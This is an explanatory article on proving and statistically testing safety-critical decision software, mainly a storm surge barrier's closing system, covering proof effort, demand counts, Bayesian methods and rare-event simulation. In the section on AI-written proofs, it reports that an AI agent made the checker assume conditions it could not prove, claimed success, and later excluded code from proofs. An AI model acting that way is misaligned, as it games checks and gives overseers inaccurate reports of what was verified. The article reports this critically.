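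A proof about a program's source code doesn't cover the machine code that the compiler produces and the computer runs. Donaldson and collaborators used random testing to look for faults in the compiler and verifier of Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs. If such a compiler silently produces wrong machine code, neither reviewers nor the verifier will detect the error. Donaldson is not fully convinced that bugs in verification tools are a serious danger in practice. Engineers can reduce the risk by using a compiler that has been proved correct, such as CompCert for C, or by testing the machine code.

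Hardware needs different evidence, because a proof about BesW cannot prevent a valve from rusting or a pump from losing power. The proof can show that the software responds correctly to the failures in the model, but engineers must still measure how often those failures occur. Proving the program correct therefore lowers the barrier's pfd only by the share that software mistakes contribute.

### Proofs written by AI

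Until recently, the main reason for not proving programs correct was the amount of work it took. Donaldson reports that the operating system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and needed about 165,000 lines of proof, and that CompCert has more than five lines of proof for every line of the compiler. At those ratios, the 450,000 lines of BOS would have needed between 2.4 and 8.5 million lines of proof. Adding one feature to seL4 later took about a person-year of further proof work.

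Large language models suit this work because a separate, conventional program can check their proofs. A mistaken proof wastes time, but the checker rejects it. Donaldson considers the leading models of late 2025 a step change in the ability to write proofs. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make formal verification mainstream, and the results of 2026 support this.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a 77,700-line collection of security software, almost all written by AI agents. The agents also wrote the proofs, and the checking tool confirmed 49,280 separate conditions. A junior developer had taken about six weeks to write and prove a comparable version of one encryption program. The agents needed about six hours of human supervision, a fortieth of the working time. Philipp estimates that the agents reduced human work by a factor of 20 to 40 after allowing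 for review and preparation, but stresses that this estimate rests on a single comparison.

Other projects report large reductions in human labour on different tasks. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes translating all 1,276 statements in a textbook from one proof language to another. This took about two person-days, and the company estimates that the same work by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three existing programs, produced with almost no human labour. The work uncovered real bugs in a drone's autopilot, which is better evidence of its value than the number of theorems, since many of the theorems may be trivial.

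Verifying a whole program is harder than proving a single specification. In *Vero* (2026), the model GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of individual specifications when it wrote both code and proofs, but even with such high scores, programs were often not completely verified. For a storm surge barrier, the unproved specifications might include the most important rule. Concurrency, where several processes run at once, adds further difficulty. BOS consists of many such processes, but *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) notes that earlier tests of AI provers left concurrency out almost entirely. Newer models will probably do better with both whole programs and concurrency.

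AI helps less with the size of a model checker's search because, as Donaldson points out, a language model can't reduce the number of states in a system. But it can help write the models to be checked. *Specula* (2026) describes a fully automatic system in which AI agents write specifications of system code for a model checker.

The builders of BOS decided in the 1990s that proving the code correct was not worth the effort. The team that replaces BOS should reconsider that decision, because the effort required may have fallen by a factor of ten or more.

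Making proofs easier to produce does not make the specification right. An agent could prove that a program implements "close when the forecast exceeds 3.00 m", and the checker would accept the proof even though the rule does not specify what to do at exactly 3.00 m.

Philipp found mistakes of this kind. In one program for secure connections, the agent swapped two values in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because no specification stated the correct order. The fault appeared only when the program exchanged encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent program for the same task. Testing two copies of the agent's program against each other would not have revealed it, because both would have computed the same wrong keys.

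Many of the proofs also covered less than a reader might expect from the word "verified". The proofs for all the protocol software and the newer encryption methods showed only that the program would not fail while running, for example because a number was too large to store. With that guarantee, BOS would be less likely to crash in a storm, but it could still decide to hold when it should close.

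An agent may also get a proof accepted by weakening what has to be proved. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove certain conditions, it had the checker assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp banned the practice. The agent later excluded many pieces of code from the proof instead. Some exclusions were legitimate, so they could not be banned automatically and people had to judge them.

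People who know the barrier should therefore write or approve the requirements for a new BOS before an agent starts work, and the agent should have no permission to change them. Reviewers should also receive a list of every assumption the proof makes and all the code it does not cover. They can read that list without following millions of lines of proof, but they need to know the barrier well enough to recognise an assumption that will fail in a storm.

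## Work out how much test evidence the target needs

Even a complete proof leaves the pfd unknown, because it assumes that the requirements, the water model and the hardware are correct. Testers can check all three together by running the whole system on realistic demands and counting the failures. Those failures are rare, so the testers first have to work out how many demands they need.

### Counting demands without a failure

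Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability *p*, independently of the other demands. It handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show that the pfd is below *p*, testers choose *n* so large that a system with a pfd of *p* or worse would probably fail at least once. If they accept a chance *a* that such a system gets through, they need

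(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *a*, or *n* ≥ ln *a* / ln(1 − *p*).

Engineers call 1 − *a* the confidence, so *a* = 0.05 means 95% confidence.

| Target for the pfd | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A target ten times stricter needs ten times as many demands, but raising confidence from 95% to 99% adds only about half as many again. At 95% confidence, the number of demands needed is roughly 3 divided by the target.

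Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen (1997), in *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems*, stress that this kind of confidence is a property of the test. 95% confidence means that a system missing the target would have passed at most one time in twenty, not that the pfd has a 95% chance of being below the target.

The test can also reject good systems. A system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than a target of 1 in 1,000, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 demands. Developers who want to pass reliably have to build a system far better than the target requires.

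At the Maeslant barrier, one live closure a year would take 299 years to support the norm of 1 failure in 100 demands. Twenty-six yearly closures without a failure would show only that the probability of failure on demand is below about 11%, and a planned closure in calm weather is easier than closing in a storm. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from simulated demands.

The same formula applies to wrong acts. To show at 95% confidence that the barrier acts wrongly no more than once per century, testers would need nearly 16 million independent decisions without a wrong act, equivalent to three centuries of ordinary weather.

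### What one failure does to the count

Testers can decide in advance to allow one failure. A system with a pfd of *p* then passes a test of *n* demands with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Reaching 95% confidence takes 473 demands for a target of 1 in 100, or 4,742 for 1 in 1,000, about 58% more than if no failures were allowed.

They have to choose this rule before they start. Suppose they plan 299 demands, see one failure, and extend the test to 473. A system with a pfd of 1 in 100 now has two ways to pass, and its chance of doing so rises from 5% to 7.6%.

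Developers repair the fault that caused the failure, so they next test a different program. One approach, which Korhonen and colleagues attribute to Parnas, is to discard the earlier results and start again. This guards against a bad repair, but it also discards the evidence that the developers made a serious mistake, and it encourages repeated attempts. If each repair leaves the pfd at 1 in 1,000, every new series of 2,995 demands has a 5% chance of success, and after fourteen attempts it is more likely than not that at least one has succeeded.

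Littlewood and Wright proposed counting the failure as evidence and assuming that the repair changed nothing. For a pfd of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, their method requires a total of 4,602 demands with no failures, 6,635 with one failure and 8,402 with two. They preferred a stricter rule, which requires a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. This rule also requires 4,602 demands with no failures, but 9,229 with one and 13,855 with two.

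Neither approach accounts for a repair that makes the system worse. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that only a long run without failures can rule it out. A cautious assessor can combine the two approaches by requiring both a complete new series of tests for the repaired version and a total that still counts the old failures.

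### The expected pfd

The confidence calculation gives an upper limit on the pfd, but the yearly cost of wrong holds depends on the average pfd. The assessor can calculate an average with Bayesian statistics, starting with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of the pfd, and updating it with the test results.

The simplest prior is uniform, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *n* successes, the probability density at *p* becomes (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the average of this distribution is

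expected pfd = 1 / (*n* + 2).

Reaching an expected pfd of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 998 successes, a third of the number needed for 95% confidence. Fewer are needed because the expected pfd is an average, which can meet the target even when there is a substantial chance that the true pfd is worse.

Hardly anyone believes a uniform prior. Before any tests, it gives an expected pfd of one half and only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system meets a target of 1 in 1,000. But it lets us calculate the chance that a failure-free record will continue. After *n* successes, the chance of another *s* without a failure is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *s* + 1). Even after a long record, the chance of an equally long run without a failure (*s* = *n*) is therefore only about one half.

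### The limits that two papers set out in 1993

Some systems have targets far beyond these numbers. Regulators ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours from flight-critical aircraft systems. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this target is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. One copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies tested at once would run for 114 years before the first failure.

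They also examined *reliability growth models*, which predict future failures from how failures become rarer as developers remove faults. They fitted one to experimental data from six programs. For the first program, it predicted that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less. In data from one command and control system, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while the total running time grew almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining tests with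 other evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not as high as one failure in a billion hours.

Butler and Finelli concede an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and can be tested much faster than real time. If an input comes once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, meeting even their extreme target takes only 16 days of testing. They set such systems aside because flight computers process ten or more inputs a second.

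Decision software for a storm surge barrier is close to this exception. Suppose a simulated storm covers 36 hours. Running 29,956 of them in real time would take 123 years, but at a thousand times real speed one computer would finish in 45 days. The 1993 argument therefore rules out testing to a target of 1 in 10,000 with the steel gates, but not in simulation.

Cheap computing has weakened the argument for aircraft too, since a million simulated copies running at once would reach 10 billion hours in a little over a year. But the simulation would have to reproduce conditions that occur once in a billion hours, and nobody has the records to check that it does.

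Another option is to test redundant channels separately. If two channels fail independently and either can act alone, each needs a probability of failure on demand of only 1 in 100 for the pair to reach 1 in 10,000. Under the method of Gottschalk and colleagues, each channel needs 97.5% confidence so that both together give 95%. This requires 368 test demands per channel, instead of 29,956 for the pair. The saving depends entirely on the channels failing independently, and Gottschalk and colleagues' own neural networks did not.

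Without such a shortcut, direct evidence for a self-driving car's perception system would take at least an estimated 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost more than a trillion euros, because people have to establish the right answer for each one.

Some engineers object to the whole calculation. Aviation specialists surveyed or interviewed for a project of ONR, the British nuclear regulator, argued that treating software runs like coin tosses is a mistake and creates exaggerated confidence. Their industry relies on a strict development process instead. They pointed out that since 1992 no certified jet airliner has been lost because its software failed to meet its requirements.

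Software does the same thing every time in exactly the same circumstances. The formula uses probability because nobody knows which storm will come next or whether it will trigger a fault. But the objection does identify two weaknesses. The first is that the calculation is only as good as the selection of test storms. The second is that meeting the requirements isn't enough. The 737 MAX crashed with software that met its requirements, so testers have to judge results by what the situation needed.

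### Sizewell B, where the experts could not agree on 1 in 10,000

The required pfd for the computer-based shutdown system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station was originally 0.0001 and was later relaxed to 0.001, according to *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). In the early 1990s, nuclear experts reviewed how the software had been produced, tested and analysed, but could not agree that this evidence gave enough confidence in the original figure.

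The operator and regulators then reconsidered the safety of the whole plant. They concluded that 1 in 1,000 was enough for the software, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the simple secondary system. The regulators accepted this lower claim based on the quality of the development process and extensive analysis of the code. Testers ran a large set of statistically representative demands only after the reactor had its licence, and the results supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence. According to Korhonen and colleagues, the testers decided when to stop using the stricter kind of rule that Littlewood and Wright preferred, based on predicting future demands.

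The tests came too late to influence the licence, but they confirmed it. Demonstrating a target of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would have taken ten times as many demands.

Bishop and colleagues also describe a line of reasoning that seemed to be in use at the time. If experts are fairly sure that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000, surely they can safely treat it as 1 in 1,000? The answer depends on what happens if they are wrong. Suppose they believe with probability 1 − *x* that the pfd is at most *y*. In the worst case, the pfd is exactly *y* if they are right and 1 if they are wrong, so the expected pfd is

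*y*(1 − *x*) + *x*.

With *y* at 1 in 10,000, this stays within 1 in 1,000 only if the experts are at least 99.91% sure. But a system that failed on every demand would fail its first test, so passing even a few tests rules out the worst case and makes the reasoning much more useful.

### Combining a belief with tests in the worst case

Bishop and colleagues turned this into a method now called *conservative Bayesian inference*. A complete prior requires a probability for every possible pfd, which no expert can honestly give. The method uses only one or two beliefs that the expert can defend. It then considers every prior that agrees with those beliefs, updates each with the test results, and reports the most pessimistic result.

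The belief might be that the software contains no fault that could ever make it fail on a demand. A proof can support this, though never with certainty. The simplest theorem for this case, which follows from the formulas of Bishop and colleagues, is:

> Suppose the pfd is 0 with probability θ, where 0 < θ < 1, and nothing else is known about it. Suppose also that the system handles *n* independent demands from its operational profile without a failure. Among all priors that give a pfd of 0 probability θ, the highest possible probability of failure on the next demand is the maximum, over all *z* from 0 to 1, of
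>
> (1 − θ) *z* (1 − *z*)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *z*)ⁿ].

The worst prior puts all the doubt at a single intermediate value, *z*. If *z* were large, the system would probably have failed during the tests, and if it were tiny, the fault would hardly matter.

If the target is 1 in 1,000 and a proof makes the assessor 50% sure that the software has no such fault, the theorem gives 278 failure-free demands. The worst value of *z* is then about 0.0046, or 1 in 218. Software that bad would survive 278 demands with a probability of 0.28, so the chance that there is no fault rises from 50% to 1/1.28, or 78%. Multiplying the remaining 22% by 0.0046 gives 0.001, which is the target.

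An assessor may instead want 95% confidence, in the Bayesian sense of a 95% probability that the pfd is no more than 1 in 1,000. The worst prior then puts all the doubt just above 1 in 1,000, where the system misses the target but is hardest to catch. The numbers are very different:

| Belief that there is no fault (θ) | Demands for an expected pfd of 1 in 1,000 | Demands for 95% probability of 1 in 1,000 or better |
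|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39 | 747 |
| 50% | 278 | 2,943 |
| 10% | 1,100 | 5,140 |

A 50% belief greatly reduces the number of tests needed to meet a target for the expected pfd, but the 95% requirement still needs almost as many as the 2,995 demands given by the ordinary formula. A supplier who reports that 278 tests were enough may be right about the expected pfd, but not about the 95% requirement.

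Nobody can defend a belief that a learned component has no faults. The assessor might still be 90% sure that its pfd is below 1 in 2,000, for example because of results from a similar system. Bishop and colleagues calculate that the worst-case expected pfd is then 0.1 before testing, 0.0013 after 50 failure-free demands and 0.0009 after 100. It never falls below 1 in 2,000, however many more failure-free demands follow, because the worst-case prior puts all of the 90% belief at exactly that value.

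Later researchers extended the method to other claims and to tests with failures. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, proved a general theorem for any number of beliefs about ranges of the pfd. They also measured how much the required testing falls when the shape of the prior is assumed without justification. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% chance that the next 46 will succeed. When they kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and let the rest of its shape vary, the requirement rose to 46,861 demands, about ten times as many.

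A failure damages the claim much more here than in the ordinary count. One failure proves that the software has a fault, which rules out the belief that the theorem above relies on. The assessor then has no basis for excluding a pfd close to 1, however many successes follow. To support a claim after a failure, the assessor must have stated another belief in advance, for example that the software is very probably good even if it is imperfect.

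This severity is useful when there is little evidence. But the result depends heavily on the stated beliefs, and the experts at Sizewell B could not agree on theirs. An assessor should therefore repeat the calculation with a lower θ. If the claim holds at both 10% and 50%, the disagreement does not affect it.

### Four assumptions that often fail

Every number so far assumes that testers draw the demands from the operational profile. Suppose a system fails in 5% of storms with a swollen river and in no others. If 10% of real storms have a swollen river, the system's pfd is 0.005. If only 1% of test storms do, it fails on 0.0005 of the tests. It then has a 22% chance of handling 2,995 test demands without a failure and appearing to meet a target of 1 in 1,000. If the tests had the same mixture of storms as real operation, that chance would be about one in three million.

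Some real demands will be of kinds the testers didn't consider. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022), Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues assume that the system always fails on these demands and subtract their share from the target failure rate. In their example, a component that recognises stop signs has a target of 0.002. If 0.0005 of its uses are out of scope, the tests have to show a failure rate of no more than about 0.0015. For a barrier with a target of 1 in 1,000, the required tests would double to about 6,000 if one storm in 2,000 were unforeseen. If one storm in 1,000 were unforeseen, no number of tests would be enough.

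The second assumption is that demands are independent. Ten slightly altered copies of 300 storms make 3,000 tests, but if the system treats all the copies of a storm alike, they count as only 300 and support a claim of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. Repeated runs of one prompt through a language model raise the same problem. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the conclusion significantly, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the conservative method to tests that are not independent. Software that runs for months between demands also keeps state from earlier operation, so tests that always begin with a fresh start will miss a fault that appears only after 200 days.

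Third, someone or something has to judge each result correctly. If the judge randomly overlooks one failure in ten, the problem is minor, because 3,328 demands then provide as much evidence as 2,995 judged without error. It is much worse if the judge makes the same mistakes as the system. For example, if testers use the barrier's own water model to decide whether a simulated storm needed a closure, they will mark every error of that model as a success, however many storms they run.

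The last assumption is that the tested software is the same as the software in service. Strictly, any update resets the test count to zero, even a new compiler or a changed threshold. Developers can sometimes argue that a change can't affect the decision, but they need separate evidence for that. Automating the whole test and running it again is often less work.

### How to judge a claim

An assessor should first establish what the pfd figure will be used for, because that determines the confidence required. ONR's guidance calls for high confidence, such as 99%, when tests have to justify the equipment itself. For models of a plant's total risk, it allows a best estimate at 50% confidence, since the other figures in such models are also best estimates. For a pfd of 1 in 10,000, 99% confidence requires about 46,000 tests and 50% requires about 7,000, so a supplier must not rely on the smaller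 number to justify the equipment.

ONR also expects two separate arguments, one showing that the developers worked well and one based on independent checks of the finished product. Statistical tests are part of the second. The table lists what to ask for in the tests and what should lead an assessor to reject the claim.

| Ask for | Reject the claim if |
|---|---|
| The target, the confidence and the stopping rule, with proof that they date from before the test | The supplier chose or changed any of them after seeing results |
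| The operational profile, its sources and the method for drawing demands from it | The developers picked the test demands, or demands outside the profile alone use up the target |
| The number of separate situations behind the test runs | The count treats near-copies as independent demands |
| The method for judging results, and a trial of it on planted failures | The judge relies on the same model or data as the system |
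| A log of every run, including aborted runs and earlier series | Failures are missing from the count without a reason that an independent reviewer accepts |
| The exact version tested and the version in service | They differ, and nobody has shown that the difference is harmless |
| Any prior belief, the evidence for it and the worst-case result | The belief rests on the same tests that the calculation counts again |

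An assessor who rejects a claim may still be able to accept the system, because the evidence may support a weaker figure. Suppose a supplier claims a pfd below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, based on 3,000 simulated storms without a failure. According to the log, the supplier ran ten variants of each of 300 storms, one storm after another, and updated the software after run 2,000. Only the last 1,000 runs used the current version, and they cover 100 storms. If variants of a storm behave alike, the assessor can accept a pfd below about 3 in 100. To reach 1 in 1,000, the supplier needs to run another 2,895 different storms without a failure or a software update.

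## Create test demands for events that almost never occur

A supplier who needs 2,895 more storms can't wait for them, because the record at Hoek van Holland since 1888 contains only ten levels above 3 m. Testers can get demands from four sources, listed from most to least realistic: recorded events, recorded events made worse, long simulations of possible weather or traffic, and searches that steer a simulation towards failure. The less realistic sources can supply more demands, but it is harder to show that their results apply to the real world.

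### Recorded storms and harsher versions of them

A recorded storm has a realistic combination of wind, tide and river flow, but old records seldom contain everything the software reads. BOS recalculates water levels every ten minutes, whereas van den Brink and de Goederen relied on charts read by eye for the years before 1987. They also raised the 1888 water levels by 31 cm to match the sea and land levels of 2009. Nobody in 1953 made the kind of forecast BOS uses, so testers have to recreate one. If they use the levels the water later reached as the forecast, they test the software with perfect forecasts, which it will never have in a real storm.

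To get more demands from the same record, testers can raise the surge, move its peak to high tide, disable a gauge or add a flood on the Rhine. Van den Brink and de Goederen give a formula for the effect of the river:

level at Rotterdam − level at Hoek van Holland = 0.0000408 × (*Q* − 1,750),

where the levels are in metres and *Q* is the flow at Lobith in cubic metres a second. The highest flow on record, 12,280, adds 43 cm. A storm that reached 2.70 m at Hoek van Holland would then reach 3.13 m at Rotterdam, so a storm that needed no closure becomes a demand. It also tests the rule for closing at the turn of the low tide, which applies when the river is high.

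Nobody knows how likely such an altered storm is, so the share of altered storms that a system fails is not a pfd. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, built similar tests for automated cars. They used 11,701 recordings of one car cutting in front of another to work out how distance and relative speed vary. They then chose extra cases from the dangerous end of that range, including some that required braking as hard as the hardest 1% in the recordings. Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, avoided a collision in all 36 cut-in cases. In another set of cases, where a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crosswalk, it hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs. That is a serious weakness, but the program wouldn't necessarily hit 79% of such pedestrians on real roads, because the testers deliberately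 included many difficult cases.

### Thousands of years of simulated weather

Van den Brink and de Goederen obtained their 6,282 years of weather from seasonal forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run 51 seven-month forecasts every month since November 2011, and has produced smaller sets for earlier years back to 1981. Each run is a physically possible course of weather, even though it can't predict the weather on a particular day months ahead. The researchers dropped the first month of each run, because runs that start from almost the same weather stay similar at first. They joined the remaining half-years in pairs and used a model of the North Sea to turn wind and air pressure into water levels.

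The simulated levels were slightly too low. The highest level of an ordinary year came out at 2.36 m, compared with 2.43 m in the measurements, and the scale σ at 0.252 m instead of 0.264 m. The researchers corrected every level to match both figures:

corrected level = 2.43 + 0.264 × (simulated level − 2.36) / 0.252.

A simulated 3.00 m therefore becomes 3.10 m.

At one demand every ten years, the 6,282 years contain about 630 demands. If the decision software handled them all correctly, testers could claim with 95% confidence that its pfd is below about 1 in 210. That would be useful evidence for a barrier whose norm is 1 in 100, but far from enough to demonstrate a software target of 1 in 1,000.

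Even this data set contains only 30 pairs of levels above 3 m that occurred less than a month apart. The researchers therefore counted pairs above 2.5 m and found 601 that occurred within a week of each other. The number of pairs falls exponentially as the threshold rises, and only 3.2% remain at 3 m, which is about 19 pairs, or one every 330 years.

This estimate has a wide 95% range, from 150 to 810 years, mainly because the correction depends on only 128 years of measurements. Simulating more years would hardly narrow it. Counting pairs above a slightly different threshold changed the estimate by only about 10%.

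For river flow, the researchers gave each simulated half-year a randomly chosen stretch of the 1901–2000 record from the same season. This method assumes that storm surges and high river flows are unrelated. *Precipitation and wind*, a page by the Dutch weather institute KNMI, describes how the link between rain and wind was checked in 17 runs of a global climate model, about 500 simulated years. After ten days of extreme rain in the Rhine basin, the chance of a severe north-north-westerly wind was about 4%, compared with 1% normally.

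Van den Brink and de Goederen consider the assumption approximately true for river flow and sea level. Both findings may be right, since rain takes days to travel down the Rhine and the storm may be over by then. But swollen rivers may be more common in real storms than in the simulated ones, so testers should include extra storms with swollen rivers and correct for their number afterwards.

The simulated years also don't include the forecasts that BOS would have received during each storm, so testers have to add forecast errors. The most dangerous errors are so rare that random draws almost never produce them.

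### Importance sampling

Suppose again that forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 cm, and that the barrier closes too late if the water rises more than five standard deviations, or 1.25 m, above the forecast. The probability *p* of such an error is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Estimating *p* from *n* random draws gives a relative error of about 1/√(*np*), so a relative error of 10% requires 100/*p*, or about 350 million draws.

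*Importance sampling* draws the rare values more often and then corrects for having done so. In this example, we draw from a normal distribution centred on 5 instead of 0, so about half the draws exceed 5. Each of those counts as a small fraction of a failure. This *weight* is the probability density of the value under the real distribution divided by its density under the shifted one:

*w*(*x*) = e^(−*x*²/2) / e^(−(*x* − 5)²/2) = e^(12.5 − 5*x*).

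| Value drawn | Late closure? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | No | 0 |
| 5.2 | Yes | 1.37 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5.7 | Yes | 1.13 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 6.1 | Yes | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The estimate is the average contribution. For these four illustrative draws it is 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, already close to the true value. The remaining error arises because the contributions differ, with a variance of about 5.7*p*². A 10% relative error therefore takes 5.7/0.01, or about 570 draws, some 600,000 times fewer than with ordinary sampling. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to rare outputs of language models.

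The method depends on the testers knowing where the failures are. Suppose the software also has a plausibility check that rejects any forecast more than four standard deviations above the level the water actually reaches, and then leaves the barrier open. Errors that large in that direction have a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Draws centred on +5 practically never fall below −4, so the testers would still report 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with an error of 10%, although the true probability of failure would be about 110 times higher. The reported error measures only how much the draws vary, so it doesn't account for failures in a region that no draws reached.

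An easy precaution is to add ordinary draws. In this example, 100,000 ordinary draws would have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure from the plausibility check.

### Splitting

Importance sampling requires a formula for the weights, which can be hard to find for a storm that develops over 36 hours. *Splitting* breaks a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common. It needs only a simulator that can save its state and continue from there with new random events.

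Suppose a closure fails if it falls 120 minutes behind schedule. We place marks at 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 minutes. If one closure in ten reaches the first mark, and one in ten of those that reach any mark goes on to the next, the probability of failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. To estimate it, testers proceed as follows:

1. They simulate 1,000 closures. About 100 fall 20 minutes behind, and the simulator saves the state of each at that moment.
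2. They start 1,000 new runs from the saved states, each with different random events. About 100 of these fall 40 minutes behind.
3. They repeat this up to the last mark and multiply the six observed shares.

This takes 6,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the relative error would be about 23%, and ordinary sampling would need more than 18 million runs to match it. In practice the error is larger, because runs that start from the same saved state resemble each other.

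Splitting can also miss a type of failure entirely. Suppose a software fault stops the gates in one demand in 10,000, but only when the closure is exactly on schedule, because two messages then arrive at the same moment. Only the first 1,000 runs can reveal the fault, because the later stages start from closures that are already late. Those runs have about a 10% chance of revealing it. If they don't, the testers report about one failure in a million when the true rate is one in 10,000. Ten complete repetitions would raise the chance of seeing the fault to only 63%. Repeating the procedure with a different measure of progress, such as the number of failed parts, may reveal types of failure that a measure of delay misses.

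### Searching for failures

Both methods work better if testers already know how the system can fail, and a search can help them find out. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely ways for a system to fail. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices and uses the scores they receive to improve later ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes the method's use on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft.

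The program controls the random events in a simulated encounter by choosing the starting values of the simulator's random number generators. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a failure as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. A run's score is the sum of the logarithms of its successive events' probabilities, which ranks runs in the same order as multiplying the probabilities would. A run without a failure gets the worst possible score, so the run with the best score is the most likely failure the search has found.

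Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, used the method to look for inconsistencies in the flight paths that an aircraft's computer predicts. It found more failures, and more probable ones, than the methods they compared it with. The ACAS X testers also used a version of the method to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. Rijkswaterstaat could compare BOS with its replacement in the same way, searching for storms that only the new software handles wrongly.

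However, a search does not give a pfd. One system might have a single way to fail, with a probability of one in a million. Another might have a million ways, each with a probability of one in a billion. The search would find a more likely failure in the first system, but the second fails 1,000 times as often. The number of failures found doesn't give the pfd either, since it depends on how long the search ran and how the runs were chosen.

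A search that finds no failures is reassuring only if it would have found one that existed. Testers can check this by planting faults and seeing whether the search finds them. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) warns that searches often vary only a few hand-picked quantities and work poorly when many vehicles move at once. Its method changes the vehicles' paths directly and penalises traffic that differs too much from normal.

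It works best to search for failures before estimating their probability. Testers can centre their importance sampling on each failure they find, then estimate the probability from a fresh set of weighted runs. This still isn't a guarantee, because neither kind of simulation necessarily covers every possible scenario, as the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out.

### A driving program in simulated traffic

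In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used importance sampling to estimate a crash rate. They simulated traffic based on recordings of human drivers, made the vehicles around the autonomous one perform dangerous moves more often than they would in reality, and weighted the results to correct for the difference.

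The simulated route copied the University of Michigan's test site, with its six sets of traffic lights and three roundabouts. Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours on cloud computers. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. The runs also exposed unexpected faults. In one roundabout, the program replanned its path around a car that was edging in and then got stuck. Its developers fixed this fault, so the crash rate no longer exactly describes the current program. The results appeared in the study's first version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), so they do not show how good driving programs are today.

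Autoware.Universe was also an easy case for the method because it crashed often, about once every 330 miles. Ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes, enough for a 10% relative error, in about 33,000 miles. For a program as safe as a human driver, it would need about 33 million miles. Accelerated testing matters most for such a program, but the failures it has to find are much rarer and can be easier to miss.

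The researchers checked the simulated traffic against real crash data. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in five years of Michigan data, and the mix of crash types resembled Ann Arbor's. This is good evidence that the simulation reproduces how human drivers behave around each other, but real drivers may behave differently around an automated car. The researchers also gave Autoware.Universe the true positions of all vehicles, so its crash rate excludes crashes that would begin with a failure to detect something.

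They later drove a real car running Autoware.Universe around the test site while a computer added virtual traffic. The car had various kinds of crash, consistent with the simulation. This result supports the simulation of the car's movements but not of its perception, because the researchers again bypassed perception.

### Near-demands that call for holding

All these methods produce demands, so a system that always acts would pass every test. To measure how often a system acts when it shouldn't, testers need *near-demands*, which are situations that look alarming but don't call for action. Calm weather is of little use for this, because almost no closing rule would trigger a closure on a calm day.

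eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the US rule also known as FMVSS 127, includes two tests of this kind. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate 25 mm thick, like those used to cover holes during roadworks. In the other, it passes at the same speed between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 m apart. The system fails if it brakes at least 0.25 g harder than the driver does, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

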